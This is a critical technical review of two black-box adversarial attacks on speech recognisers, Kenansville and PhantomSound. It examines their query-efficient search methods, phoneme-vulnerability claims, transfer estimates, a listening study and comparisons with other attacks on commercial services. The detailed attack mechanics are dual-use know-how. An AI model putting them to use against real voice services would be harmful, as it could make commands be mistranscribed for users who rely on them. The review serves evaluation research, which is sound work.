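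The attacker finds the threshold by binary search. A one-second clip has 16,000 coefficients, which the attacker can rank from weakest to strongest. The first query removes the weakest 8,000. If the transcript is wrong, the next query removes only 4,000, and if it is still correct, the next removes 12,000. Each query halves the remaining range. Since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, 14 halvings are enough to find one coefficient among 16,000, which fits the paper's cap of 15 queries. (The coefficients of a real recording come in pairs of equal strength, so 13 would do.) Removing one coefficient at a time could take thousands of queries.

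Halving the search range assumes that removing more components never corrects a wrong transcript, which is not guaranteed for speech recognisers. The search always finds a point where the transcript changes, but removing fewer components may also change it, with less distortion.

### Why fifteen queries are enough

Kenansville needs few queries because it searches only for the number of components to remove. The recording determines the order in which they are removed. Doubling the length of the clip adds one query. Sign-OPT and Occam also search along a single line, but they use most of their queries to look for a better direction, which Kenansville never does.

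The untargeted goal matters just as much. Removing every component of a word leaves silence, which no recogniser can transcribe correctly, so an attack on a whole word always succeeds once it removes enough. But people may not still understand the word at that point. A targeted attacker has no such guarantee, because removing components produces only a few different transcripts before silence, and the attacker's chosen phrase is very unlikely to be one of them.

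Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on whole words, using recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and five recognisers: two from Google (a standard model and one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech-1 and the older CMU Sphinx. The attack achieved a success rate of at least 85 per cent on every recogniser with no more distortion than GSM, the speech compression used in second-generation mobile phones. Simpler methods did worse. White noise made Google's service mistranscribe 35 of 100 words, with a quality score of 1.06 on PESQ, a telephone standard that runs from 1 (bad) to 5. Deleting random slices of audio had a success rate of at most 71 per cent, with a score of 1.7. The paper doesn't give a PESQ score for Kenansville itself.

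The GSM limit does not reliably indicate how audible the damage is. It is measured as the mean squared error between the original and altered waveforms, but speech compression puts its errors where listeners are least likely to notice them. Kenansville does nothing to hide its errors beyond choosing weak components. Mean squared error also does not account for how loud the speech is. Abdullah and colleagues report an average error of 0.0067 for SSA attacks on single phonemes. If samples are scaled between −1 and 1, that would be an SNR of about 2 dB for speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, and 11 dB for speech at 0.3.

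Phonetics contributes nothing to the query savings in these word-level attacks, because the attacker treats every word alike. Phonetic knowledge becomes relevant only when the attacker wants to alter part of a word and must choose which part.

### Altering one phoneme at a time

For the phoneme experiment, Abdullah and colleagues used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which phoneticians have marked where each speech sound begins and ends. They chose 24 speakers, half of them women, from four American dialect regions, and used ten sentences from each speaker. These 240 recordings contain 7,600 labelled phonemes, or about 32 per sentence. The researchers altered only one phoneme in a sentence at a time and ran the same binary search.

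With the Fourier version, altering a vowel caused an error more often than altering a consonant, and a lower threshold was enough. Abdullah and colleagues state that this pattern held on every recogniser they tested, although their charts show only Google's standard model and Wit. With SSA, they found all phonemes about equally vulnerable.

The pattern in the charts is less clear. TIMIT divides speech more finely than the usual 44 phonemes, and each chart ranks 51 of its sounds by success rate. If vowels were no different from other sounds, the median vowel would rank around 26th. It ranks clearly higher on Google's model, at 12th or 13th, but only 19th or 20th on Wit, where consonants take the first nine places. Some rankings look like the result of small samples. The sound in the middle of "measure", which is rare in English, ranks last on Google and third on Wit. The paper doesn't report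 how many examples of each sound it tested, and the charts have no error bars.

The contrast with SSA is also less sharp than the text suggests. In the SSA chart for Google's model, vowels, nasals and glides (including h, which TIMIT classes as a glide) fill the first 31 of the 51 places, and nearly all the rest are stops, affricates and fricatives. The order does not look random, though the differences in threshold may be small. On Wit the classes are much more mixed.

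### Possible reasons for the vowel pattern

Abdullah and colleagues suggest two explanations that they have not tested. The first is that vowels are vulnerable because they are the most common phonemes in English and have a very regular structure, so a recogniser might learn the pattern of their formants too rigidly and fail when it changes. The second is that the effect is weaker under SSA because many recognisers use a Fourier transform to compute their features, so removing Fourier components changes their input more directly.

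How often a sound occurs does not explain the ranking well on its own. The most common English vowel, the weak one at the start of "about", ranks 25th on Google's model, behind nearly all the other vowels. The much rarer vowel in "bout" ranks third. Common consonants such as t, n and s are in the lower half.

Phoneme length fits the rankings better. The highest-ranking vowels on Google's model are those of "boat", "bout", "bat", "bait" and "boot", which are all fairly long in American speech. The three lowest are weak, short vowels, and the quick taps in "muddy" and "winner" are near the bottom of the whole list. A longer phoneme gives the attacker more audio to alter, which alone could make it more vulnerable. But s is a long sound and ranks only 33rd, and the long vowel of "boy" ranks 47th on Wit.

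Another experiment in the paper also suggests that length matters. To study damage to the rest of the sentence, Abdullah and colleagues removed half of the coefficients in a 31-millisecond window instead of searching for a threshold over the whole phoneme. They report in the preprint that the damage had no visible connection with the type of phoneme. This would be expected if vowels were vulnerable mainly because they are long, though the experiment also measured success differently. The 2021 version omits this finding and no longer mentions vowels in its abstract, but keeps the vowel claim in the text.

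The Kenansville attack uses a 31-millisecond window, chosen as the average length of a phoneme in its data, but that average seems too short. One of the TIMIT sentences in the paper, "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", has 11 words and about 32 phonemes. At 31 milliseconds per phoneme it would last about one second, but at a conversational pace it would take nearly three. The average phoneme would then last almost 90 milliseconds, and the window would cover only about a third of it.

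The effect of a phoneme's energy is hard to separate from the effect of the method. The paper describes the threshold both as a number of coefficients and as a percentage of the strongest one, and the two behave differently. If the threshold is 10 per cent of the strongest amplitude, a simple calculation for random noise suggests that only about 6 per cent of the components in 31 milliseconds of even hiss fall below it, because most have similar strengths. In a vowel, a few bands are much stronger than the rest, so the same threshold removes most of the components, often including the upper formants. A low threshold for vowels might therefore show only that the same setting removes more of a vowel than of a fricative.

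If the threshold is a number of coefficients, the comparison reverses. In random noise, the weakest half of the components holds a share of the energy equal to

$$\int_0^{\ln 2} u\,e^{-u}\,du = \frac{1-\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.15,$$

whereas in a vowel it holds far less. Vowels would then be more vulnerable even though they lose a smaller share of their energy. But they are also louder than most consonants, so a small share of a vowel can still be more sound than a large share of a weak fricative.

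Frequency could also contribute. The mel filters are narrowest at the low frequencies that identify a vowel, so a change there affects more of the recogniser's features. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to remove the same amount of energy over the same length of time from vowels and consonants and compare the error rates.

The vowel rule could save an attacker queries. A 31-millisecond phoneme has about 500 coefficients at 16 kHz, so searching it by repeated halving takes nine queries. Searching every phoneme in a 32-phoneme sentence for the weakest would take nearly 300, compared with nine for a single well-chosen vowel. Abdullah and colleagues did not measure this saving, for instance by comparing vowels with randomly chosen phonemes under the same query limit. Their attacker also had phoneme boundaries marked by experts, which a new recording would not have. And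 success is no longer certain, because a recogniser can sometimes reconstruct a word even when one of its sounds is missing entirely.

### Errors beyond the altered sound

A single altered phoneme often damaged more than its own word. Abdullah and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs in two transcripts. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists of word counts, it is

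$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for identical counts and 0 if the transcripts share no words. The averages differed widely between recognisers:

| Recogniser | Average similarity after altering one phoneme |
|---|---|
| Google, standard model | 0.78 |
| DeepSpeech-2 | 0.70 |
| DeepSpeech-1 | 0.40 |
| Wit | 0.36 |

From these values, Abdullah and colleagues estimate that one altered phoneme makes Wit mistranscribe the next seven words out of ten, and Google the next two. Converting scores to word counts this way works if the recogniser replaces words one for one in a sentence without repeated words. If it drops words instead, losing half of them gives a score of 0.71, not 0.5. An average score of 0.36 could also come from many sentences that were lost almost entirely and a smaller number that were unaffected. For example, Wit returned just "nope" for the sentence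 about the dark suit after a change to the g of "greasy", and "stop" for "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" after a change to one s.

The paper attributes the spread of errors to recognisers using the words they have already transcribed to predict the next one. This explanation is incomplete, because errors also spread to earlier words. Google's model turned "the emperor had a mean temper" into "syempre Hanuman Temple" after a change to the first sound of the last word. A recogniser that scores complete sentences can revise earlier words when later sounds change. Altering a consonant can also cause severe errors, as it does in three of the paper's four examples.

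Differences in design may explain the gap between the two DeepSpeech models. Abdullah and colleagues point out that the first computes its features with a fixed formula, while the second learns them from spectrograms.

### Estimated transfer between recognisers

The paper's table of transfer between recognisers covers attacks that alter whole words with SSA. Each column is the recogniser on which the attacker makes the examples, and each row is the recogniser the attacker wants them to fool.

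| Meant to fool | Made on Google, phone | Made on Google, standard | Made on Wit | Made on Sphinx | Made on DeepSpeech-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone | 100% | 13% | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| Google, standard | 78% | 100% | 10% | 74% | 7% |
| Wit | 83% | 65% | 100% | 81% | 31% |
| Sphinx | 42% | 22% | 14% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSpeech-1 | 87% | 70% | 52% | 80% | 100% |

These figures are estimates. Abdullah and colleagues calculated the average distortion needed to fool the second recogniser, then counted how many examples made for the first reached this level. They did not test those examples on the second recogniser, so the count may include some that would fail and miss some that would succeed. The same relative change also produces a larger squared error in a loud word than in a quiet one, which makes the comparison less reliable. The diagonal does not follow the formula, since only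 some of a recogniser's own examples can reach their average distortion.

It is still plausible that examples made on Google's phone model, which took the most distortion to fool, would fool weaker systems more often than examples made on those systems would fool it. In the 2021 version, Abdullah and colleagues use this result to argue that an attacker could run the search on a local model and send no queries to the target, but the table cannot show how often that would work.

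### The listening study

The attack is useful only if people still understand the altered speech. Abdullah and colleagues recruited 89 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 61 responses after removing incomplete and duplicate ones. The participants listened by phone to a partly altered recording of a conversation, about a minute long, and wrote down what they heard. A response counted as accurate if its phonemes matched the original exactly.

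Average accuracy was 0.98 for normal audio and 0.90 for altered audio. A paired t-test gave $p = 0.024$, above the significance threshold of 0.01 that Abdullah and colleagues had set when planning the study. They therefore called the difference not significant and concluded that the alteration did not hinder understanding.

That conclusion is too strong. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the same result would be evidence that the attack makes speech harder to understand. A strict threshold reduces the risk of claiming a difference that does not exist, but here the attack looks better when the test finds no difference. Based on the reported numbers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss of accuracy is roughly 1 to 15 percentage points.

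The study was also too small to settle the matter. The paper's sample-size calculation lists an effect size of 0.05, which would have required more than 4,600 participants. The stated minimum of 51 fits an effect size of 0.5, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The observed effect was about 0.3. With 61 participants and a significance threshold of 0.01, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

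The evidence for harm is not strong either. The test statistics are consistent with 55 of 61 participants being accurate on the altered audio (the paper's table says 56) and 60 on the normal audio. Five people would then have failed only on the altered version and nobody only on the normal one, and an exact test of that difference gives a $p$-value of about 0.06. The drop also appeared only with the male speaker, since all 61 participants understood the altered female voice. The study used altered words, so it doesn't show how noticeable a change to a single vowel is.

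### Later tests of the method and of phoneme vulnerability

Later researchers tested the Fourier version on whole recordings at fixed SNRs, which requires no queries. *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems* (Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues, 2021) tested it on DeepSpeech with LibriSpeech recordings. The WER was 9.9 per cent on clean audio, 11.4 per cent at 30 dB, 14.8 per cent at 25 dB, 27.7 per cent at 20 dB, 56.5 per cent at 15 dB and 83.4 per cent at 10 dB. The WER therefore began to rise sharply at about 20 dB, where the attack removes about 1 per cent of the recording's energy.

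More recent recognisers held up better. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested seven models, including three versions of wav2vec 2.0, on the same collection. Wav2vec 2.0 learns from unlabelled speech before it learns to transcribe. Above 20 dB, the attack did not raise the WER significantly, and below that level people could easily hear the change. Olivier and Raj note that the examples released with the original paper have poorer sound quality than LibriSpeech, so Kenansville may work best on recordings that are already difficult. *DistriBlock* (2023) reports similar results from tests at 10, 15 and 25 dB, where only the strongest setting, 10 dB, was a genuine threat.

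An attacker who adjusts the threshold for each recording would do better than these averages suggest, since some recordings fail earlier than others. Still, the results indicate that Kenansville needs a louder perturbation to keep its query count low. Occam's untargeted attacks reached 29 to 40 dB, although they counted as successful if a single word was wrong.

None of these three tests compared phonemes. In the most recent phonetic work, *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025), Dar, Yan and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples for DeepSpeech with 16 phonetically varied phrases. The successful perturbations tended to move vowels towards the neutral first vowel of "about" and to replace consonants with other consonants. This suggests that effective perturbations follow phonetic patterns even when the attacker doesn't plan them, but it doesn't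 show which phoneme is easiest to attack.

*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) offers a closer comparison. It studies targeted attacks in English and German that change one sound in a phrase, such as turning "can" into "con". It tracks how the attack's parameters behave for simple vowels, diphthongs (vowels that glide from one quality to another, as in "boy") and consonants, with seven examples of each per language. Because it has so few examples and its attacks aim for a chosen sound, it can neither confirm nor refute the claim that removing weak components harms vowels most.

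## PhantomSound: starting the search from fragments of speech

Like Kenansville, PhantomSound works with single speech sounds, but it adds new ones to a recording instead of removing parts of those already there. Guo and colleagues designed it for services that return only a transcript, and an attacker can use it to produce either any wrong transcript or a chosen one. It first adds short fragments of recorded speech until the transcript changes as the attacker wants, then makes the added sound quieter. Guo and colleagues chose speech fragments because recognisers often return no text for noisy audio, which leaves a search that starts from random noise without feedback.

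### When a recogniser returns nothing

Decision-based attacks come from image recognition, where this problem does not arise. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, whose untargeted version starts from an image of random pixels. An image classifier gives every image, even a meaningless one, a label from a fixed list. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so a random image will very probably get a different label from the original. If it doesn't, the attacker draws another image. The attack then moves towards the original in small random steps and keeps each step that leaves the label wrong. It adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, the rate at which a yes-or-no answer carries the most information.

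Guo and colleagues describe adding random noise to a recording of "stop". While the noise is faint, the service still transcribes "stop". When the noise gets louder, the service returns no text, rather than a different word. Mixing in the whole word "backward" failed in the same way in their test on Google's service. They conclude that each command occupies a separate region of possible audio, surrounded by audio for which the service returns no text. In an image classifier, by contrast, the regions for different classes touch.

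These gaps are less of an obstacle than Guo and colleagues suggest. Suppose a targeted attacker starts from a clear recording of "backward" and gradually mixes in "stop". To run a binary search, the attacker only needs to know whether the transcript is still "backward", so an empty transcript is as useful as a wrong word. Occam, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, also starts from speech of the target phrase, and succeeded every time on commercial services.

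Guo and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two versions of DeepSpeech, starting from noise, and it never finished. The models returned empty text for the noise, and small changes to the noise made no difference. This result depends on counting an empty transcript as a failure. Under the plain definition of an untargeted attack, any output other than the correct text is a success, so the attack would have succeeded at the start. Excluding empty transcripts is reasonable if the attacker wants the recogniser to return a wrong word, but the result is then an argument against starting from noise, not against decision-based searches in general.

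Google's service was the most likely to return nothing for unclear audio, while Amazon's returned some text for every input. On a service like Amazon's, a phonetic start would have to help in some way other than avoiding empty results. Guo and colleagues do not report how often each service returned nothing, and their tests date from 2023 or earlier.

An attacker can start from a whole spoken phrase or only part of one. A whole phrase gives the right transcript immediately but is easy to hear, so *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) lowers the volume of the target phrase before adding it to the recording. PhantomSound instead builds up to the target from smaller pieces of speech.

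### Adding fragments one at a time

The first stage takes as input the original recording $x_0$, the target text $y_t$, a collection $D$ of speech fragments, and a limit $K$ on failed attempts.

1. Submit $x_0$ and calculate $\epsilon = \text{CER}(f(x_0), y_t)$, the character error rate of its transcript measured against the target.
2. Draw random noise $v$, with a value between 0 and 0.1 for every sample in the recording.
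3. Pick a fragment from $D$ at random and add it to the noise to form the perturbation $\delta$.
4. Submit $x^* = x_0 + \delta$.
5. If $\text{CER}(f(x^*), y_t) < \epsilon$, store $\delta$, lower $\epsilon$ to the new value and replace $x_0$ with $x^*$, so that the next fragment goes on top of this one.
6. Otherwise, discard $\delta$ and add one to the number of failures.
7. Return to step 2 until there have been $K$ failures.

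The complete perturbation is the sum of the stored pieces. The search is greedy, so it never removes a fragment it has accepted, even if a later fragment would have worked better without it.

Guo and colleagues add noise to vary the fragments, so trying the same fragment twice can give different results. If the noise values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, their average of 0.05 is a constant offset that makes no sound, and they vary around it with a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.029. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, this gives an SNR of about 11 dB, so the noise is not faint, and each accepted fragment adds more. Guo and colleagues report that the initial distortion, measured as the sum of squared changes, ranges from 50 to 1,600. In a one-second clip, the noise would contribute about 53 (including the offset), so it would account for nearly all of the distortion at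 the low end of that range.

In the pseudocode by Guo and colleagues, only failed attempts count towards $K$. Each accepted fragment reduces the remaining edits by at least one, and "stop" is eight edits away from "backward", so the search can accept at most eight fragments. With $K = 100$, their setting for untargeted attacks, it would take between 101 and 109 queries. The pseudocode has no rule for stopping at the target, so the search continues until it reaches the limit on failed attempts. Every attempt after the target is reached fails, because the CER cannot fall below zero. An attacker would presumably add a rule to stop earlier.

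Whether 100 failures are enough depends on how often a random fragment helps. If the chance is $p$ at every step, a path with four accepted fragments involves on average

$$\frac{4(1-p)}{p}$$

failures. This stays within 100 if at least one fragment in 26, or about 4 per cent, brings the transcript closer to the target. Guo and colleagues do not report this rate.

The CER test can also lead the search into the gaps it is supposed to avoid. An empty transcript has a CER of exactly 100 per cent, because every character of the target is missing. A search from "stop" to "backward" also starts at 100 per cent, so it correctly rejects an empty transcript. But the starting CER can be higher: turning "forward" into "no" takes six edits, and the target has only two letters, so the CER is 300 per cent. The search would then accept an empty transcript as a large improvement and continue from audio for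 which the service returns nothing.

For an untargeted attack, Guo and colleagues replace the CER test with the condition $f(x^*) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct text. If the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, it would hardly ever stop. Once a fragment has changed the transcript, adding more will rarely restore it, so almost every attempt would succeed and the number of failures would barely rise. The code used in the experiments presumably differs, perhaps by returning to the clean recording after each success.

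### From "stop" to "backward"

Guo and colleagues illustrate the first stage with an example in which four accepted fragments change the transcript from "stop" to "stopwhat", then "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward". The table adds the CER at each step, which the paper does not give. The table's last column compares the words by sound instead of spelling, counting "backward" as six speech sounds (b, a, k, w, er, d).

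| Transcript | Edits to "backward" | CER | CER without spaces | Edits in speech sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 8 | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| stopwhat | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 6 |
| stalk what | 7 | 87.5% | 75% | 5 |
| back what | 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 2 |
| backward | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

"Stopwhat" and "backward" both have eight letters, and only the w is in the same place, so seven substitutions turn the first into the second. "Stalk what" has the a and k of "back" as well as the w, but it still needs seven edits: deleting the s, changing t to b and l to c, deleting the space, and changing "hat" to "ard".

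The CER therefore does not fall from "stopwhat" to "stalk what". The algorithm accepts a fragment only if the CER is strictly lower, so it would discard the one that produced "stalk what" and try again from "stopwhat". If spaces did not count, the CER would fall at every step. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they treat spaces, and their example is inconsistent, since "stopwhat" has no space and "stalk what" does. If the service had returned "stop what" as two words, the CER would have stayed at 100 per cent and the algorithm would have rejected the first fragment.

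The example explains the idea, but it cannot be an exact record of the algorithm running with plain CER. Guo and colleagues do not identify the service or the four fragments, or say how many attempts failed between them. Two steps are also large for a single phoneme. The first adds the whole syllable "what", and the last reduces the edit distance by four. A recogniser's language model could turn a small change in sound into a different word, but a fragment longer than one phoneme would explain these steps just as well.

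Measured in speech sounds instead of letters, the first fragment brings no improvement, since "stopwhat" has gained a w but also has an extra sound to remove. The second helps because the k at the end of "stalk" is correct. CER compares spellings, and English spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but turning one into the other takes four edits, so an attacker aiming for "write" could match its sound perfectly and still have a CER of 80 per cent. Comparing pronunciations from a dictionary would avoid this problem without extra queries, but PhantomSound doesn't do so.

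### Making the added sound quieter

At the end of a successful first stage, the recogniser returns the desired text, but people may easily hear the fragments. PhantomSound then adjusts the perturbation with a version of Sign-OPT, which combines the answers to many small random changes into an estimated gradient. For the current audio $x$ and $Q$ random noises $\mu_q$, Guo and colleagues write

$$\nabla L(x) \approx \sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_q\,\mu_q, \qquad s_q = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x+\sigma\mu_q) \neq y_t, \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x+\sigma\mu_q) = y_t, \end{cases}$$

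where $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. Noises that destroy the target transcript count positively, so moving against the sum takes the audio away from them.

The estimate is useful only when the audio is near the point where the transcript changes. If the perturbation is much louder than necessary, none of the noises changes the transcript, so every $s_q$ is −1 and the sum is a random vector. Sign-OPT avoids this by testing each change at the lowest level that still works, so its estimate points towards quieter perturbations. The formula in the PhantomSound paper has no term for loudness, although according to the accompanying text, the process continues until the perturbation's power falls below a set limit.

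Guo and colleagues' main change is to use each estimate more than once, which can save queries. For example, suppose $Q = 30$, as in their experiments, and the attacker needs 20 small steps to make the perturbation quiet enough. With a new estimate for every step, each step takes 30 queries for the estimate and one to check that the transcript is still right, for a total of 620 queries.

PhantomSound instead keeps moving in the same direction until a step breaks the attack, then returns to the last working audio and makes a new estimate. If each estimate lasts for five successful steps, it costs 30 queries for the estimate, five for the successful checks and one for the failed step, or 36 in all. Four such rounds provide the 20 steps for 144 queries, a saving of 77 per cent. With $m$ successful steps per estimate, the average cost of a step is

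$$\frac{30 + m + 1}{m} = 1 + \frac{31}{m}$$

queries. This is 7.2 for five steps and 4.1 for ten. For one step it is 32, slightly worse than without reuse. Guo and colleagues do not report how many steps an estimate usually lasted. The failed step is not entirely wasted, because it shows that the audio is now close to the boundary, where the next estimate will be informative.

The saving over the original Sign-OPT is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Guo and colleagues write that Sign-OPT uses each estimate only once, with a small step. But Cheng and colleagues designed Sign-OPT to choose the length of each step with a line search, which tries several distances along the estimated direction. Five equal steps in one direction end at the same place as one step five times as long, so PhantomSound's reuse of an estimate is also a simple line search. A search that doubles the distance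 each time could reach that place in fewer queries.

PhantomSound also uses fewer queries for each estimate, which makes the estimates noisier. It uses 30, whereas Cheng and colleagues used 200 for images. They found that using fewer queries added noise and slowed progress, though the search ended at about the same distortion.

The fragments could also help by reducing the number of samples to adjust. In the idealised calculation for Sign-OPT, 30 queries on a one-second clip gave an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient was only 0.035. If the random noises covered only a fragment, the cosine with the gradient over that fragment would be about 0.15 for 50 milliseconds and 0.06 for 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues show finished perturbations shorter than the original recording, but they do not say whether the noises $\mu_q$ cover the fragment or the whole clip.

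Sign-OPT starts an untargeted attack by testing 100 random directions and continues with the best one. PhantomSound instead keeps all the perturbations that passed the first stage and makes each of them quieter, so one search can produce several adversarial examples. This lowers the average number of queries per example, but an attacker who needs only one example benefits less.

### What the fragments contain

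PhantomSound uses "phoneme" inconsistently in describing its method and its data. In the method, the attacker builds $D$ by splitting the target command into its phonemes, then adds each one at its "corresponding position" in the recording. For "backward", this would give six sounds in a known order. The attacker would try a k because the target contains one, and could place it in the middle of the word.

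The data section, however, describes clips cut at random. Guo and colleagues wanted examples of all 44 English phonemes from many speakers, but considered it too much extra work to extract them from TIMIT, the labelled collection used in the Kenansville experiments. Instead, they took 200 recordings by 200 speakers from Speech Commands, a Google collection of 35 spoken words, removed the silence, and cut out 453 clips of 50 to 300 milliseconds. They do not mention labelling the clips or checking which sounds they contain.

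Guo and colleagues say this procedure follows the "scikit phoneme dataset", which they describe as containing five vowels. The dataset's documentation, scikit-fda's *skfda.datasets.fetch_phoneme*, describes curves sampled at 256 points, each with a speaker label, rather than audio clips. SCBmeanfd's *Phoneme data*, which documents what appears to be the same collection, lists 4,509 curves showing the energy at different frequencies for five labelled sounds. Only three of these are vowels, and the other two are the "sh" of "she" and a consonant from "dark". The dataset therefore offers no precedent for treating random, unlabelled clips as phonemes.

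A random cut will rarely contain exactly one phoneme. Phonemes last roughly 90 milliseconds at a conversational pace, so a 50-millisecond clip may hold only part of a vowel, while a 300-millisecond clip may hold three or four sounds. Guo and colleagues cite a typical word length of 281 to 387 milliseconds, so the longest clips could contain a whole short word. If that were the target word, the attack would start from complete target speech, much as Occam does. Random cutting also favours long sounds such as vowels, because a random point is more likely to fall within them. Some phonemes are missing, since none of the 35 words contains the "ch" of "cheese" or the "oy" of "boy".

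The number of queries depends on which version of $D$ the attacker uses. A random draw would produce the k once in every six attempts on average if the collection contained only the six sounds of "backward", and once in 44 if it contained all 44 phonemes in equal numbers, with one per clip. In 100 attempts, an attacker drawing at random from 453 clips would try only about 90 different ones.

With the random clips, the only phonetic information the algorithm uses is that the clips come from human speech. This may still help, because speech, unlike random noise, has the formants and rhythms that recognisers are trained to turn into letters. But the attacker does not know which sound a clip contains, whether the target includes that sound, or where it belongs in the recording. Each query shows only whether a clip moved the spelling of the transcript closer to the target, and the search has to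 use those results to find a useful combination of clips.

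## What PhantomSound's experiments show

Guo and colleagues presented PhantomSound at a security symposium in October 2023. In tests on commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, they report that it needs about 300 queries for an untargeted adversarial example and about 1,500 for a targeted one. They also report that it costs 93.1 per cent less than the best earlier black-box attacks for untargeted examples and 65.5 per cent less for targeted ones, but their price calculation involves only one earlier attack. None of the tests measures how much the speech fragments contribute.

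### Untargeted attacks on four services

The recordings were mostly one-word commands such as "down" and "yes", plus ten longer commands spoken by one volunteer. Guo and colleagues obtained 148 untargeted adversarial examples from about 44,000 queries, or roughly 300 each. The table gives the averages for each service and the targeted results. The times are the number of queries multiplied by the service's response time.

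| Service | Untargeted queries | Time | Targeted queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 345 | 1.7 minutes | 1,997 | 10 minutes |
| Microsoft | 251 | 2.4 minutes | 1,232 | 12 minutes |
| Amazon | 215 | 94 minutes | 1,229 | 9 hours |
| IBM | 314 | 7 minutes | 1,548 | 35 minutes |

Amazon's service took 26 seconds to answer each query because recordings had to pass through its online storage. The "5 minutes" and "25 minutes" in the paper's abstract match the total length of the submitted audio, at one second of audio per query, so they don't show how long an attack takes.

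The averages divide all queries by the number of finished examples, so if one search yields three examples, an attacker who needs only one may need up to 900 queries. The paper also lists 6,219 untargeted adversarial recordings, which would have taken nearly 1.9 million queries at 300 each. Guo and colleagues don't explain how these recordings relate to the 148.

Any change to the transcript counted as a success. Some changes were serious. Amazon's service transcribed "right" as "wrong", and IBM's transcribed it as "left". But of the 59 example transcripts in the paper, six only change "right" to "write" or "yes" to "yeah", and one leaves "yes" unchanged.

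PhantomSound needed the most queries on Google's service, which was the most likely to return nothing, and the fewest on Amazon's, which always returned some text. This fits the idea that empty transcripts waste queries, but it also means that the lowest query count came on a service where there were no empty transcripts for PhantomSound's fragments to prevent.

General-purpose searches did at least as well as PhantomSound. In untargeted attacks limited to 200 queries, Occam and the five other decision-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested all succeeded on every clip. On Google's and Microsoft's services, which appear in both papers, Occam's perturbations had SNRs of 31 and 29 dB respectively, and the simpler Boundary Attack's had SNRs of 26 and 15 dB. PhantomSound used 345 and 251 queries on the same two services.

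Guo and colleagues do not report SNRs. Their benchmark for a quiet perturbation is a sum of squared changes of 10, which two volunteers did not notice. In a one-second clip of speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the speech itself has a sum of 160, so the benchmark corresponds to

$$10\log_{10}\frac{160}{10} \approx 12 \text{ dB}.$$

If the finished perturbations were close to this level, PhantomSound used more queries than Occam and ended with much louder noise. The comparison is not exact, because Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on sentences and songs, where one wrong word is enough for the attack to succeed. A single clear word may be harder to change.

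### Targeted attacks and their failures

For the targeted attack, Guo and colleagues give detailed results for four phrases on each of the four services. Each target differs from the original phrase in one word, as when "turn right" becomes "turn left". PhantomSound reached the target in 14 of the 16 cases. It failed to turn "call mom" into "call 911" on Google's and IBM's services.

For the other three phrases, the number of queries rose with the number of letter edits. Turning "off" into "on" took two edits and an average of 1,230 queries across the services. "Right" to "left" took four edits and 1,483 queries, and "read" to "delete" took five edits and 1,770 queries. Three phrases are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern from a search that measures its progress in letters.

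"Call 911" was the hardest target, even though "mom" and "911" are only three edits apart. This may be because "911" has three syllables when spoken, and the CER doesn't measure partial progress towards them. If a fragment made the service return "call nine", the result would sound closer to the target. But "call nine" is four edits from "call 911", whereas "call mom" is three, so the search would discard the fragment.

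The targeted averages in the table include only successful searches. Google's average of 1,997 queries, for example, covers three phrases and excludes the one that failed. Guo and colleagues do not report how many queries the failed searches used before stopping.

PhantomSound reports an overall success rate of 68 per cent for the targeted attack, but not the number of attempts. The 16 cases it details have a success rate of 88 per cent, so the 68 per cent must come from a different set. The paper also gives 68 per cent for perturbations played through a loudspeaker against Google's service, which may be a coincidence.

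### The comparison with Occam

Guo and colleagues compare their 1,500 queries at 68 per cent success with Occam's 30,000 at 100 per cent, and conclude that PhantomSound uses 95 per cent fewer. This leaves out the cost of failures. If a successful search takes $q_s$ queries, a failed one takes $q_f$, and a share $p$ of searches succeed, the average cost of one success is

$$q_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,q_f.$$

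With $p = 0.68$ and 1,500 queries for every search, including failures, PhantomSound needs about 2,200 queries per success, which is 93 per cent below Occam's budget. If failed searches took 5,000 queries each, it would need about 3,850. Failed searches would have to take around 60,000 queries each before PhantomSound needed as many as Occam, so counting failures does not by itself eliminate the difference. On Google's service, where Occam's budget was 10,000 queries, the same adjustment gives about 2,900 for PhantomSound, a reduction of 71 per cent.

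The formula treats a failure as random, so another attempt might succeed. That may be true for an attacker who would accept any of several targets, but one who wants a particular phrase could try repeatedly and never reach it. Guo and colleagues list the lack of a guarantee for arbitrary inputs and targets among the attack's limitations.

The larger problem is that the two attacks had different tasks. Occam started from the target phrase and moved towards an unrelated song or sentence, so the transcript didn't have to keep any of the original words. In the cases described in detail, PhantomSound had to change only one word of an otherwise correct phrase. Occam also used most of its query budget to make the perturbation quieter, with diminishing returns. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on DeepSpeech, its SNR rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

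A fairer test would run both attacks on the same recordings and targets with 2,200 queries each, then compare how loud their perturbations were. Occam would have a working example by then, but it is unknown whether PhantomSound's perturbation would be quieter.

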